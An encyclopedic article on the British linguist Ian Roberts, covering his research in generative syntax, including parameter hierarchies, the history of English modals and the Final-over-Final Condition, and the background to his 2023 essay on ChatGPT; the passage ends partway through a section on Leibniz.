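# Ian Roberts: his career in syntax and the essay on ChatGPT with Noam Chomsky

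## Who is Ian Roberts, and what did he write in each of his posts?

Ian Roberts (born 1957) is a British linguist who has been Professor of Linguistics at the University of Cambridge since 2000. His field is syntax, the study of how words combine into sentences, and he works mainly on how sentence structure differs between languages and changes over the centuries. Linguists know him for his books on the history of English and French, on Welsh, and on language change in general. He became more widely known in March 2023, when the *New York Times* published "The False Promise of ChatGPT", an essay he wrote with Noam Chomsky and Jeffrey Watumull, Roberts's former doctoral student. The three argued against the idea that language models work as human minds do. Language models, such as those ChatGPT runs on, are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment.

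### The theory he works in

Roberts works in generative grammar, the research tradition that Chomsky began in the 1950s. Generative linguists describe a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language as an explicit system of rules. For example, English speakers know that "Do you like fish?" is a sentence and "Like you fish?" is not, but they usually can't say why. Linguists look for the rule that explains the difference.

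Chomsky holds that children could not acquire such rules from what they hear alone. Universal Grammar (UG) is the theory of what children themselves bring to learning a language. According to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Ian Roberts* page, Roberts's work assumes that humans are born with a capacity specific to language, which needs only simple stimulation from the environment to develop. Many linguists and psychologists reject this. Those who accept it have to explain why the world's languages differ when every child starts with the same capacity.

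The principles and parameters approach, which Chomsky set out around 1981, is an answer to that puzzle. In this approach, all grammars share fixed principles and differ only in certain parameters, which a child sets from what it hears. Roberts and Roussou (2003), in *Syntactic Change*, give the standard example. One principle is that every clause has a subject, and a parameter determines whether speakers must pronounce a subject pronoun. "Parla italiano" is a complete Italian sentence meaning "he or she speaks Italian", while "Speaks Italian" is not a complete English one. On the classic account, the Italian verb's ending carries enough information to identify the missing subject, unlike the English verb's.

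Later work in the tradition tied parameters to grammatical items such as tense endings, "that" and "the", which linguists call functional categories. Children have to learn these items anyway, so setting parameters becomes part of learning vocabulary. In the same period, Chomsky developed the minimalist programme, an attempt to explain grammar with as little machinery as possible. Its central operation, Merge, joins two items into one unit and can apply again to its own output, without any fixed limit. For example, Merge joins "the" and "book" into "the book", then "read" and "the book" into "read the book".

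### Bangor, Los Angeles and the missing agent

Roberts's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists a BA in linguistics and French from the University of Wales, Bangor, in 1979, which included a year at Aix-en-Provence. After a year of master's study at Salford, he moved to the University of Southern California in Los Angeles in 1981. He spent 1983-4 as a visiting scholar in Chomsky's department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and finished his PhD under Osvaldo Jaeggli in 1985.

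The thesis became his first book, *The Representation of Implicit and Dethematized Subjects* (1987). An implicit subject is an agent that the sentence doesn't name. In "The ship was sunk", no word names the person who sank it, yet a hearer understands that somebody did. One can add "to collect the insurance", and the purpose belongs to that unnamed person. "The ship sank to collect the insurance" is odd because it has no agent at all. A dethematized subject is a subject position to which the verb gives no role of its own. In "The ship was sunk", "the ship" stands where an agent normally would, but it is the thing that went down. Roberts argued that the agent of a passive is present in the grammar of the sentence and is not just the hearer's guess. In a 1989 article with Mark Baker and Kyle Johnson, he went further and treated the passive ending itself as the element that receives the agent's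 role.

### Geneva, Bangor again, and Stuttgart

From 1985 to 1993 he taught at the University of Geneva, first as an assistant in English linguistics, then as *maître-assistant* and finally as *chargé de cours*, roughly a lecturer. In 1991 he also became professor and head of linguistics at Bangor, his old university, and he held both posts for two years. He left Bangor in 1996 for the chair of English linguistics at Stuttgart, where he stayed until 2000.

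The main book of these years is *Verbs and Diachronic Syntax* (1993), a comparative history of English and French. Its evidence is mostly about the position of the verb. French speakers put the verb before an adverb like "often" (*Marie lit souvent le journal*), while English speakers put it after ("Marie often reads the paper"). Generative linguists analyse the French order as the result of the verb moving leftwards, from beside its object to the position where the clause carries its tense. English verbs once moved in the same way. Biberauer and Roberts (2012), in *Towards a Parameter Hierarchy for Auxiliaries*, reuse an example from the 1993 book, dated about 1482, in which "made" comes before "anone" ("soon"), "The Turkes .. made anone redy a grete ordonnaunce". Roberts argued that changes of this kind are changes in the setting of parameters. English lost the movement of ordinary verbs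 to tense, which French kept. French lost two other properties of its medieval grammar, the rule that put the finite verb second in main clauses and the freedom to leave out subject pronouns. Roberts connected those two losses.

Also in 1993, he and Robin Clark published a computational model of how children learn grammars and how grammars change as a result. At Bangor he also began working on Celtic languages. He co-organised the first conference on comparative Celtic syntax in 1992 and held a grant to study how children acquire Welsh clauses. He published a textbook, *Comparative Syntax*, in 1996. At Stuttgart he published no monograph, but he and Roussou sketched the argument of his first Cambridge book in a 1999 article, *A formal approach to "grammaticalization"*.

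### Cambridge and the making of grammatical words

*Syntactic Change* (2003), which Roberts wrote with Anna Roussou of the University of Patras, is about grammaticalization, the process by which full words turn into grammatical ones. Their opening case is the Greek future. Older Greek used the verb *thélo*, "I want", followed by a subordinate clause. Modern Greek puts the small word *tha* in front of the main verb, so two clauses have become one. Roberts and Roussou argued that in grammaticalization speakers always reanalyse existing material as a grammatical element, and that the new analysis always has a simpler structure than the old.

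To explain why this happens, we need to explain how children could get a grammar "wrong". If every generation acquired its parents' grammar without error, grammars would never change. Clark and Roberts had named this the logical problem of language change. If the speech parents heard as children was enough to set a parameter one way, why is their own speech not enough to set it the same way for their children?

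Roberts and Roussou answered by loosening the goal of acquisition, so that a child must set every parameter to fit what they hear but need not match the adults' settings. The child sets a parameter from a trigger, a stretch of speech they can analyse only if the parameter has a particular value. Sound changes can wear triggers away, and contact with another dialect can make them ambiguous. The child then chooses the simplest analysis that still fits.

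Roberts and Roussou argued that languages have not reached maximum simplicity because each simplification is local and may complicate the grammar elsewhere. They also raised a harder problem. Hundreds of recorded changes follow the same few paths, from verb to auxiliary or from demonstrative to article, although even a modest number of parameters allows millions or perhaps billions of grammars, and change ought to wander among them at random. They proposed that learners' preference for simple structures creates "basins of attraction" into which grammars drift over the centuries. They admitted that they could not say in general how much evidence a child needs before it will keep the more complex analysis. Without that figure, the theory can explain a change after it happens much more easily than it can predict one.

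### How "can" and "must" stopped being ordinary verbs

Roberts has returned most often to the case of the English modals. In present-day English, "can", "must", "may", "will" and their relatives form a separate class from main verbs. A modal goes before the subject in a question ("Can you swim?") and takes "not" directly after it, while a main verb needs "do" for both. It can stand alone when the rest of the phrase is omitted, as in "Fred can swim and Bill can too". It has no infinitive or participle, so people don't say "to can" or "she has could", and in the standard language it takes no object.

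Cowper and Hall (2013), drawing on Roberts and on the earlier work of David Lightfoot, describe the modals up to the end of the Middle English period as essentially ordinary verbs that happened to have modal meanings. These verbs took objects and had infinitives and participles. Chaucer's Miller says "I kan a noble tale", meaning that he knows one. Elsewhere Chaucer writes "I shal nat konne answere" ("I shall not be able to answer"), with "can" as an infinitive after "shall".

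Main verbs could once come before the subject in a question, or before "not", as only auxiliaries do now. Biberauer and Roberts quote "What menythe this pryste?" from the 1460s, for "What does this priest mean?", and "if I gave not this accompt to you" from a letter John Cheke wrote in 1557. A historical account therefore has to explain why modals lost the properties of verbs and why main verbs lost the word order they had shared with modals.

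Lightfoot argued in 1979 that the modals had accumulated irregularities until children could no longer analyse them as verbs. In *Agreement parameters and the development of English modal auxiliaries* (1985), Roberts looked for the cause in the verb endings instead. His central idea, worked out with Nigel Fabb, was that a verb must stand in a relation to agreement in order to give its subject and object their roles, such as agent or thing affected. In some grammars the verb's endings provide that relation, while in others it comes from the verb's position below the slot in the clause that holds tense and agreement. Middle English had the endings. As they wore away, children adopted the positional system, and ordinary verbs had to stay below that slot. The modals could occupy the slot itself, because most had never had the usual third-person ending (as in "he can") and they had no roles to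 give out when followed by an infinitive. The single change from endings to position would account for both developments.

In *Syntactic Change* the explanation moved to a different ending. In the older grammar a sentence like "I can swim" contained two clauses, much as "I want to swim" does today, and the infinitive ending *-en* on the second verb was the evidence for the second clause. Once that ending had gone, the string of words fitted two analyses:

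- older: [clause I can [clause swim-en]]
- newer: [clause I can swim]

The newer analysis has one clause and treats "can" as a marker in the tense slot. Children chose it because they prefer simple structures. No speaker would have noticed the change at the time, because the sentence sounded the same under either analysis. The difference became apparent later, when people who had grown up with the new grammar no longer used "to can" or "can a tale".

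Swedish can be used to test the two explanations. Its verbs have lost their person endings as thoroughly as any in Europe, yet its modals still have infinitives and participles (*kunna*, *har kunnat*), so the loss of agreement cannot be enough by itself to produce a class of modals like the English one. Swedish infinitives keep an ending, usually *-a*, which fits the 2003 account better, though a single comparison does not settle the matter.

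The dates also complicate the 1985 account. By 2012 Biberauer and Roberts placed the change in the modals in the early 16th century, but thought ordinary verbs kept moving to tense throughout that century and into the 17th. Anthony Warner had found that "know" and "doubt" kept the old pattern, as in "I know not", until some point in the 18th century. "Have" and "be" still move today ("Has John kissed Mary?"). This looks less like a single switch than a general rule that shrank, first to the auxiliaries and a few other verbs, then to the auxiliaries alone. Cowper and Hall accept the older facts about the modals but explain the change through the set of contrasts that the English tense system marks. The course of the change is fairly well established, but its cause is still unsettled.

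### Welsh, agreement and the textbooks

Roberts's work on Celtic languages during his Bangor years led to *Principles and Parameters in a VSO Language* (2005). A basic Welsh sentence begins with its verb, as in *Gwelodd Siôn ddraig*, literally "saw Siôn dragon". Roberts argued that the verb moves left, as it does in French, but the subject stays lower in the clause than a French subject does, so the verb comes first. On this account, Welsh therefore needs no special type of clause to produce this order. He also analysed the change in the object's first consonant, from *draig* to *ddraig*, as a mark of the object's case.

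*Diachronic Syntax* (2007; second edition 2021) is a textbook of historical syntax. Roberts takes parameters one by one, including missing subjects, verb movement, double negatives and the position of question words. For each, he shows how languages differ today and then how the same difference separates two stages in one language's history. He also proposed in the book that learners who find a property in one grammatical item prefer to extend it to similar ones. That preference became part of his later theory of how parameters are organised, the subject of ReCoS, a European Research Council project he led from 2011 to 2017.

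*Agreement and Head Movement* (2010) is the most technical of the Cambridge books. Head movement is the movement of a single word or ending, such as a verb moving to tense, and Chomsky had suggested that it might belong to pronunciation rather than syntax. Roberts tried to derive it from agreement. In minimalist theory, an element that needs certain features (the probe) searches the structure below it for an element that can supply them (the goal). As Biberauer and Roberts restate his definition, a goal is defective in relation to a probe if its formal features are properly included in the probe's. Suppose that tense has the features {tense, person and number, verb} and the verbal element below it has {person and number, verb}. The higher element has all the lower one's features, plus tense. After agreement, the lower element therefore adds nothing, and speakers pronounce it as part of the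 higher one, so the verb sounds as if it has moved.

Since then Roberts has written a good deal for non-specialists. *The Wonders of Language, or How to Make Noises and Influence People* (2017) introduces general readers to the branches of linguistics, from speech sounds to meaning. *Beginning Syntax* (2023) is for students who know no linguistics. Roberts explains in the preface that it grew out of "Structures", a first-year course he had taught at Cambridge for most of the previous ten years. An early chapter shows English speakers how much they know about their own grammar without instruction, and he introduces the technical apparatus only after that.

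The second volume, *Continuing Syntax*, covers clause structure, head movement and locality (the limits on how far apart two related elements in a sentence can be), according to Moriarty's (2025) announcement for Cambridge University Press. The third volume, *Comparing Syntax*, came out in 2026. According to Moriarty (2026), it covers word order, missing subjects and verb movement, along with less familiar topics such as polysynthesis, the building of very long words that function as whole sentences.

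### Honours and present posts

The University of Geneva gave Roberts its Latsis prize, worth 25,000 Swiss francs, in 1989. He became a Fellow of the British Academy in 2007 and a member of Academia Europaea in 2008. Bucharest awarded him an honorary doctorate in 2013, and the Linguistic Society of America made him an honorary member in 2016. Academia Europaea's *Ian Roberts* page also lists him as chairman of Generative Linguistics in the Old World, the main European society in his field, from 1993 to 2001. In 2020 Bárány, Biberauer and colleagues published *Syntactic architecture and its consequences I*, the first of three volumes of papers, many of which take up his work. One contributor, Robert Borsley, wrote from the standpoint of a rival theory of grammar.

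Roberts headed the linguistics department at Cambridge from 2001 to 2005 and chaired the Faculty of Medieval and Modern Languages from 2011 to 2015. Cambridge still lists him as Professor of Linguistics in 2026. For a time he also held a second chair at IUSS Pavia, a small state university for advanced studies in Italy. The university's notice *Linguistics at IUSS* (2023) announced his inaugural lecture as full professor for 17 January 2023, seven weeks before the ChatGPT essay appeared. He planned to argue that historical and comparative linguistics deserves a central place in cognitive science, which he thought had marginalized it through a series of misunderstandings.

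He was still on the teaching board of the Pavia doctoral programme in the summer of 2024. The full board for 2025/26, listed in *TEL PhD program* (Bischetti, 2025), does not include him, and the organisers of a workshop in Nagoya in March 2026 gave only Cambridge as his affiliation. He has probably given up the Italian post, though he could have left the doctoral board and kept his chair.

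## What did the ReCoS project try to show about how languages differ?

Linguists who worked with principles and parameters in the 1980s hoped that a few parameters would account for most of the differences between languages. One setting, such as the one that lets Italian speakers leave out subject pronouns, was supposed to determine several other properties of the language. By the 2000s they had proposed so many parameters that it was no longer clear how a child could set them all. ReCoS, short for "Rethinking Comparative Syntax", was Roberts's attempt to solve that problem by arranging parameters in hierarchies.

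### Too many grammars to search

The number of parameters grew because linguists had tied them to individual grammatical items, which differ in small ways even between closely related languages. In French, for example, a past participle agrees with a question phrase at the front of the sentence, but in Spanish it does not. Linguists call such a small difference a microparameter. A macroparameter is a major difference, such as whether heads generally come before or after the phrases that complete them. Newmeyer (2017), in *Where, if anywhere, are parameters?*, cites estimates from a handful (Steven Pinker, 1994) to between 50 and 100 (Roberts and Anders Holmberg, 2005). For noun phrases alone, Giuseppe Longobardi and Cristina Guardiano had 30 parameters in 2003 and 74 by 2017, according to Karimi and Piattelli-Palmarini.

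Each independent yes-or-no parameter doubles the number of possible grammars. Ten parameters allow 1,024 grammars, and 100 allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A child who could test a million grammars a second would need about 40 million billion years to try all 2¹⁰⁰.

Roberts had worked on this search long before ReCoS. *A computational model of language learnability and language change*, which he published with Clark in 1993, proposed that children search with something like a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. Each candidate grammar is a string of parameter values, much as a chromosome is a string of genes. The learner tests several strings against the sentences it hears, combines parts of the most successful ones into new strings, and repeats the process. Clark and Roberts also applied the model to the logical problem of language change, using 16th-century French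 as their case. A genetic algorithm makes the search faster because the learner never has to look at most of the possible grammars, but it doesn't reduce their number.

Other linguists thought the whole approach had failed. Frederick Newmeyer examined how well the missing-subject parameter applied across languages and concluded in 2004 and 2005 that linguists should abandon parameters. Martin Haspelmath pointed out in 2008 that if the approach had worked, a two-column table of parameters and settings could replace a 1,300-page book like *The Syntax of Haida*. Cedric Boeckx, who worked within the generative tradition, argued that the minimalist programme left only general principles of efficient computation in the grammar, and that such principles could hardly apply in some languages and not in others.

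In *Rethinking Comparative Syntax*, his proposal to the European Research Council, Roberts (2010) set out to answer all three. He conceded that in 30 years linguists had found hardly any parameters they generally agreed on. The Council awarded him an Advanced Grant, which his CV lists as €2.5 million for 2011-17 (Roberts, 2024). The grant paid for a team of postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, with Holmberg as consultant.

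### The word-order hierarchy

The head of a phrase is the word that determines what kind of phrase it is, and the complement is the phrase that completes it. In "visit Marge", the verb "visit" is the head and "Marge" is its complement. English is mostly head-initial, which means heads usually come before their complements. Japanese is head-final, so heads come after their complements. The Japanese for "Taroo may visit Hanako" is *Taroo-wa Hanako-o tazuneru daroo*, literally "Taroo Hanako visit may". The verb follows its object, and the word for "may" follows the whole verb phrase.

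Roberts assumed for the sake of the example that head-initial order is the default and that a head needs an extra feature to come last. The hierarchy is then a series of questions about which heads have that feature:

1. Do all heads have it? If so, the language is like Japanese or Korean, and there is nothing more to ask.
2. If not, do no heads have it? Welsh is a language of this type, as are the other Celtic languages and the Romance ones.
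3. If some do, do the verbal heads have it? German and Dutch come close to this type. In a German subordinate clause the verb follows its object and the auxiliary follows the verb, but articles come before their nouns, and so do nearly all prepositions.
4. If not, which smaller class of heads has it? The questions continue down to single words. English "enough" is the only word of degree that follows its adjective ("good enough", but "very good").

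Roberts used this hierarchy to keep macroparameters without adding anything to the theory. All the heads in Japanese happen to have the same small setting, so the learner needs only one statement to cover them, not a special "head-final" switch. Children start at the top of the hierarchy, where the statements are shortest, and move down only when they hear sentences that the current setting does not allow. Roberts therefore expected languages to move up the hierarchy over time, other things being equal, as children settle for a simpler setting than their parents had.

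He sketched four more hierarchies on the same plan.

| Hierarchy | Type at or near the top | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pronouns | Speakers can drop any pronoun if the context is clear, and verbs show no agreement | Chinese, Japanese |
| Word structure | Verbs absorb other words, such as their objects | Mohawk |
| Free word order | Phrases move freely to show what is new or under discussion | Latin, Warlpiri |
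| Case and agreement | The subject of "she slept" has the same form as the subject of "she saw him" | Latin, Russian |

The last hierarchy separates these languages from ergative ones, where the subject of "sleep" has the same form as the object of "see". Roberts called the details largely illustrative. The team planned to spend the first three years correcting them against published grammars, databases and, where possible, native speakers.

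### From 10³⁰ grammars to four million

The hierarchies reduce the number of possible grammars because each answer makes other questions irrelevant. Once a child has settled on the Japanese type of word order, the questions about verbal heads and about "enough" never arise. Twenty linked yes-or-no questions have 21 possible end points, however they branch, while 20 independent questions would have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of answers.

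Roberts took five hierarchies of 20 parameters each, purely as an illustration. A grammar consists of one end point from each hierarchy, so the total is

(20 + 1)⁵ = 21⁵ = 4,084,101.

That also makes 100 parameters, which would give 10³⁰ grammars if they were independent. His general formula is (|P| + 1)ⁿ, where n is the number of hierarchies. He defined |P| as the number of parameters, but the formula gives his total only if |P| is the number in each hierarchy. If |P| were 100, the result would be about 10.5 billion.

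The true number could be smaller, because the hierarchies interact. Languages like Mohawk, for example, always let speakers drop any pronoun. The number could also be much larger, because the reduction depends on every parameter in a hierarchy being linked to the others, which is more plausible at the top than at the bottom. If "enough" and a dozen other exceptional words can vary separately, each of them doubles the count.

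### How the hierarchies could arise without being innate

Roberts proposed that the hierarchies are not part of Universal Grammar (UG). If they were innate, he would only have replaced a long innate list with a long innate flow chart. On his account, UG might contain little more than Merge and a general scheme for categories and features. Parameters are the choices that UG leaves open, such as which heads have which features.

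The order of the questions comes from the way children learn. In *Emergent parameters*, Biberauer and Roberts (2016) propose that children posit as few grammatical features as possible and make the most of the ones they have. Neither principle is specific to language. On this account, children learning German begin with no head-final feature. When they hear *das Buch lesen*, literally "the book read", they posit the feature to describe it and extend it to all heads. They then notice that articles come before nouns, and limit the feature to verbal heads. In this way they work down the hierarchy without having it stored in their minds.

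By the end of the project, the idea that parameters are emergent had become central. In 2010 the team proposed to test it as a hypothesis, and the proposal's summary still referred to "the parameters of Universal Grammar". The *Final Report Summary*, the project's own assessment on the European Commission's research database, CORDIS, opens by describing parameters as emergent. It also makes a weaker claim about learning, that children start at the top of a hierarchy only "in the simplest case" and may begin elsewhere.

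The word-order hierarchy also changed. In the 2014 version that Newmeyer reproduces, the first question is whether the head-final feature is present at all, and the second is whether it is present on all heads. This puts Welsh at the top, where Japanese had been. The new order better fits the principle of positing few features, since a child learning Welsh needs no head-final feature.

The team also worked on topics outside the original five hierarchies, including negation, passives and the structure of noun phrases. The summary describes the results as ground-breaking but gives no figures on how many languages fit the hierarchies. It also gives no result for one of the proposal's main predictions, that a few general language types should occur fairly evenly around the world once shared history and contact between neighbours are accounted for.

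Roberts gave the fullest statement of the theory in *Parameter Hierarchies and Universal Grammar* (2019), two years after the grant ended. He argued that the central insight of principles and parameters can survive in the minimalist programme if parameters take this form. The book makes the case over 736 pages, whereas Haspelmath had asked for a two-column table.

### Do the hierarchies explain anything?

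Newmeyer objected that the hierarchies have children moving down from the top, whereas many specialists in child language think that children learn particular words and phrases first and generalise later. He also asked how much a child must already know to use a hierarchy. One question on the missing-pronoun hierarchy is whether person and number features are "fully specified" on some of the heads that look for agreement, and a child would already need a good deal of grammar to ask it.

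Newmeyer reports that Theresa Biberauer, a leading member of the team, replied to the first point in a personal communication. She said that the early stages may take place before children speak, or that children may pass through them very quickly. Either possibility would make the theory harder to test, because recordings of children's speech could then never show that the early stages did not happen. On the second point, Newmeyer understood the questions to follow from general principles of learning, though he found it unclear exactly how. He still thought the approach kept the main insights of parametric theory without innate parameters and deserved to be taken "very seriously".

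He preferred to go back to rules. If one Italian dialect uses a helping verb like English "do" and its neighbour does not, he saw no difference between a microparameter that separates them and a rule that only one of them has. The dialect of Norfolk differs from standard English in several dozen ways, most of them apparently unconnected, and treating all such differences in the world's languages as parameters would require thousands of them. Roberts in effect replies by pointing to the top of the hierarchy. A list of separate rules does not explain why the heads of Japanese should all behave alike, whereas a learner who extends every feature as far as possible would produce exactly that pattern.

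Boeckx and Leivada (2013) tested linked parameters more directly in *Entangled Parametric Hierarchies*, although not the ones from ReCoS. They took 62 of Longobardi and Guardiano's noun-phrase parameters in 28 languages and wrote a program to trace how the setting of one parameter makes another relevant. Forty-six of the parameters depended on others, and the links formed a tangle with several routes to the same parameter. One parameter had a one-step route in Arabic and a nine-step route in Salentino, which is spoken in southern Italy. For another, over a third of the possible routes occurred in none of the 28 languages. Some routes to a third parameter were self-contradictory, so no language could use them.

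Boeckx and Leivada concluded that nobody should build such a network into UG, and they expected any large set of linked parameters to have the same problems. The first conclusion is compatible with Roberts's later position, since he does not put the hierarchies in UG either. The second is more serious for him, because his small total of grammars assumes that the hierarchies branch neatly. But 22 of the 28 languages were Indo-European, so languages outside the sample may use some of the routes that these did not.

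Roberts has since begun to collect data of the same kind for clauses. In *Extending Parametric Comparison*, Baker, Isolani and Roberts (2020) planned a database of 76 clause parameters in 40 languages, to be combined with Longobardi's set for noun phrases. A Cambridge grant of £20,000 funded the work for 2020-21. A table like this can show whether languages have combinations of settings that a hierarchy rules out, but not the order in which children learn the settings.

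### The missing word order

ReCoS also continued an earlier project on word order, a subject on which Roberts disagreed with Chomsky. Robert Berwick and Chomsky had suggested in 2008 that languages may differ only in how speakers turn sentence structure into sound, and hardly or not at all in syntax itself. Roberts proposed checking whether every logical possibility occurs in some language, as it should if a difference is only a matter of pronunciation. A systematic gap would point to a restriction in the syntax. In phrases like "the boy's house", for example, all four possibilities occur, since Chechen speakers mark the possessor, Abkhaz speakers mark the thing possessed, Mangarayi speakers mark both and !Kung speakers mark neither.

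The best candidate for such a gap is the Final-over-Final Condition, which Holmberg first described in 2000. Biberauer, Holmberg and Roberts, in *A syntactic universal and its consequences*, published in 2014, state it roughly as follows. A head-final phrase cannot contain a head-initial phrase if both belong to the same domain, such as a verb together with its auxiliaries. The Germanic languages provide the clearest evidence:

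| Order | With English words | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary, verb, object | that John has read the book | English |
| Object, verb, auxiliary | that John the book read has | German |
| Auxiliary, object, verb | that John has the book read | West Flemish |
| Verb, object, auxiliary | that John read the book has | No Germanic language |

In the last row the auxiliary comes at the end of its phrase, but the verb phrase inside it begins with the verb. In the third row the mismatch is reversed, and languages allow it. Finnish and Basque, which are unrelated to Germanic or to each other, also lack the order in the last row. So does Kaaps, a variety of Afrikaans from the Cape heavily influenced by English, even though its speakers use the other three orders.

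Biberauer and colleagues explain the gap by how the head-final feature spreads. It starts at the verb and passes up from head to head. It can stop at any point but cannot skip a head, so an auxiliary can have the feature only if the verb below it does. If this is right, a language that changes from head-final to head-initial should start with the highest heads, so auxiliaries move in front of the verb phrase before verbs move in front of their objects. Late Latin fits the condition, but Lieven Danckaert found a small but real number of verb-object-auxiliary sentences in classical Latin, which the condition should rule out.

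*The final-over-final condition*, a 2017 book by Sheehan, Roberts and colleagues, extended the idea to adverbs, demonstratives and the internal structure of words. Critics have questioned both the facts and the explanation. Newmeyer cites Brian Chan's argument that the condition does not hold in Chinese, where verbs come before their objects but some particles come at the end of the sentence. Defenders can answer that such particles lie outside the verb's domain, though each exemption of this kind makes the condition harder to refute. George Walkden derived the absence of the word orders that the condition rules out from John Hawkins's theory of how people process sentences, and Andreas Trotzke and colleagues wanted to remove the condition from grammar for similar reasons. The 2017 book has a chapter against two explanations of this type.

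Hale and Stanojević (2024), in *Do LLMs learn a true syntactic universal?*, checked the facts on a much larger scale, using a program to analyse millions of sentences in languages that mix head-initial and head-final order. In Hungarian it found 320 apparent cases of the forbidden order, when about 2,840 would be expected if the positions of the verb and auxiliary were unrelated. In Basque it found 1,632 among some 7.5 million. Specialists looked at samples from Hungarian, Basque, German and Serbian and found no true violation, only errors by the program and sentences to which the condition does not apply. This is good evidence that verbs and auxiliaries do not occur in the forbidden order, but it does not bear on the Chinese particles.

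Hale and Stanojević then tested whether two of Google's language models, Gemini Pro from 2023 and the older PaLM, had learned the condition. They rearranged real sentences into a permitted and a forbidden order and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. Both models gave the permitted order a higher probability in German, Hungarian, Russian and Serbian. In Basque, Gemini Pro tended to favour the forbidden order, and PaLM rated the two almost equally. PaLM's training data contained about 26 billion words and word fragments of German but only 153 million of Basque, which is closer to what a child might hear. Hale and Stanojević concluded that the models learn the condition only from far more text than any child gets, so the argument for an innate bias still holds. However, their conclusion depends on a single language, and Basque also has no known relatives from which a model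 could have transferred the pattern.

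## How did a syntactician come to write about ChatGPT?

Hale and Stanojević tested language models on a condition that Roberts had helped to formulate, but Roberts had written almost nothing about such models before 2023. None of the books and articles on his 2021 CV has AI or language models in its title. He came to the subject through the mathematics of grammar, on which he supervised two doctoral theses. Jeffrey Watumull, who wrote the second, went on to work in commercial AI.

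### Grammar as a computer program

Chomsky borrowed much of his early method from mathematical logic. A linguist using it derives sentences from the rules of a grammar, much as a logician derives theorems from axioms. Marcus Tomalin wrote a thesis on this history, "The mathematical origins of transformational-generative grammar" (2003). According to CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the humanities and social sciences, Tomalin has belonged to the university's Machine Intelligence Laboratory since 1998 and works on speech recognition, machine translation and dialogue systems.

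In "The Linguistic Turing Machine" (2015), Watumull treated language as a computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite set of instructions, an unlimited tape for symbols, and a head that reads and writes them. Each instruction specifies what the machine writes and does next, given its current state and the symbol it reads. A machine this simple can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can.

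Watumull, Roberts and Chomsky all hold that the mind computes, so they criticized ChatGPT in 2023 for being the wrong kind of program, not for being a machine.

### The reply to Margaret Boden

In the summer of 2007 Roberts read *Mind as Machine*, Margaret Boden's two-volume history of cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others. The chapter on linguistics dismayed him. Boden gave two paragraphs to principles and parameters and five lines to the minimalist programme, followed by quotations from a hostile review, but described rival theories of grammar in some detail.

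In *The Mystery of the Overlooked Discipline* (2014), Roberts replied that cognitive scientists were ignoring results relevant to their field. He took one example from Matthew Dryer's survey of 981 languages. In 926 of them, verbs and prepositions (or postpositions, which follow the noun) stand on the same side of their objects. Roberts argued that a theory of parameters could explain this pattern through the way children acquire grammar.

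Roberts also found an inconsistency in Boden's book. She accepted the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's argument that people cannot learn their culture by generalising from experience alone, because any experience supports indefinitely many conclusions. Chomsky's best-known argument for UG, the poverty of the stimulus, has the same form, and Roberts was surprised that Boden left it out of her account of Chomsky's linguistics.

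Much of the rest deals with beliefs about generative grammar that Roberts thought people repeat without checking. One is that Chomsky's followers treat him as a guru. Roberts pointed out that many generative linguists who study meaning work with truth and reference, even though Chomsky doubts that human words refer to things in that way. Another is that grammars need confirmation from psychology, neurology or computing before anyone can call them psychologically real. Roberts thought such confirmation welcome but unnecessary. This weakens his complaint somewhat, since researchers in those fields have less reason to follow a theory that doesn't need their results.

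The article took seven years to appear. The journal *Cognition* declined to consider it because it contained no empirical results, a review for *Language* was very negative, and the *Journal of Linguistics*, which Roberts had co-edited in the 1990s, rejected it. A Romanian journal published it in 2014, with a note in which Roberts recounted this history and admitted that the piece was somewhat out of date.

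Boden had ended her chapter with about thirty pages on natural language processing, the programming of computers to handle human language. Roberts gave them two sentences because he considered the field's concerns "extrinsic" to syntax.

### What counts as recursion

Roberts and Watumull first published together in January 2014. With the psychologist Marc Hauser and the linguist Norbert Hornstein, they defended a hypothesis that Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch had put forward in 2002. It holds that the only part of language unique to both humans and language is a recursive system that builds sentence structures and connects them to sound and meaning. Critics took recursion to mean embedding one clause inside another, as in "Mary said that John left". Daniel Everett reported that speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language, keep their sentences within narrow limits and do not embed clauses.

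Watumull, Hauser and colleagues (2014), in *On recursion*, answered that recursion is a property of the procedure that produces sentences, not of the sentences themselves. They define a recursive procedure by three conditions. A finite rule determines all its possible outputs, whereas a list could record only some of them. The procedure takes its own earlier outputs as inputs, which builds structures in layers, and it can do this without limit. Merge, which can form {X, Y} and then {Z, {X, Y}}, meets all three conditions. The layers matter because one string of words can have two structures. In "the boy saw the man with binoculars", either the boy or the man may have the binoculars.

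They compared Pirahã to a machine that calculates π. The machine's rule determines that the third decimal is 1 even if its tape has room for only two. Similarly, sentences in a language might have a maximum length even though its speakers' grammar sets no limit.

This distinction is sound, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because no limit on what Pirahã speakers say could count against it. Watumull and colleagues argued that since some people have recursion and nobody can learn it, everyone must be born with it. Anyone who thinks that children learn recursion from the speech around them has no reason to accept the premise that it can't be learned.

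They also criticised experiments that used thousands of rewarded trials to train animals to recognise patterns of sounds. They wrote that no child forms a grammar from 50,000 examples of a very narrow kind, with rewards for correct responses. They added that connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, explicitly reject the kind of program they had described. In 2023 Roberts and Watumull drew a similar contrast between children and ChatGPT.

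Norbert Hornstein (2014) announced the article in a blog post, *More on recursion*, as an effort to clear up confusion. He thought there could be no real debate while critics used the word "recursion" in a non-standard way, and he called endless discussion of terminology a waste of time. In May 2014, Lobina, in *When linguists talk mathematical logic*, called the article's own definition "wholly mistaken" and blamed a misreading of the mathematical sources.

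### Was Leibniz the first to describe Merge?

The next joint paper, "Leibnizian Linguistics", appeared in *50 Years Later* (Gallego and Ott 2015), a volume on Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*. Roberts and Watumull argued that the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had anticipated Merge in the 17th century. Leibniz used the symbol ⊕ for an operation that combines any terms into one, with A ⊕ B equal to B ⊕ A. They said that this operation is Merge when restricted to two terms at a time. They nicknamed it "Lerge" and applied Leibniz's principle that two things with all the same properties are one thing.

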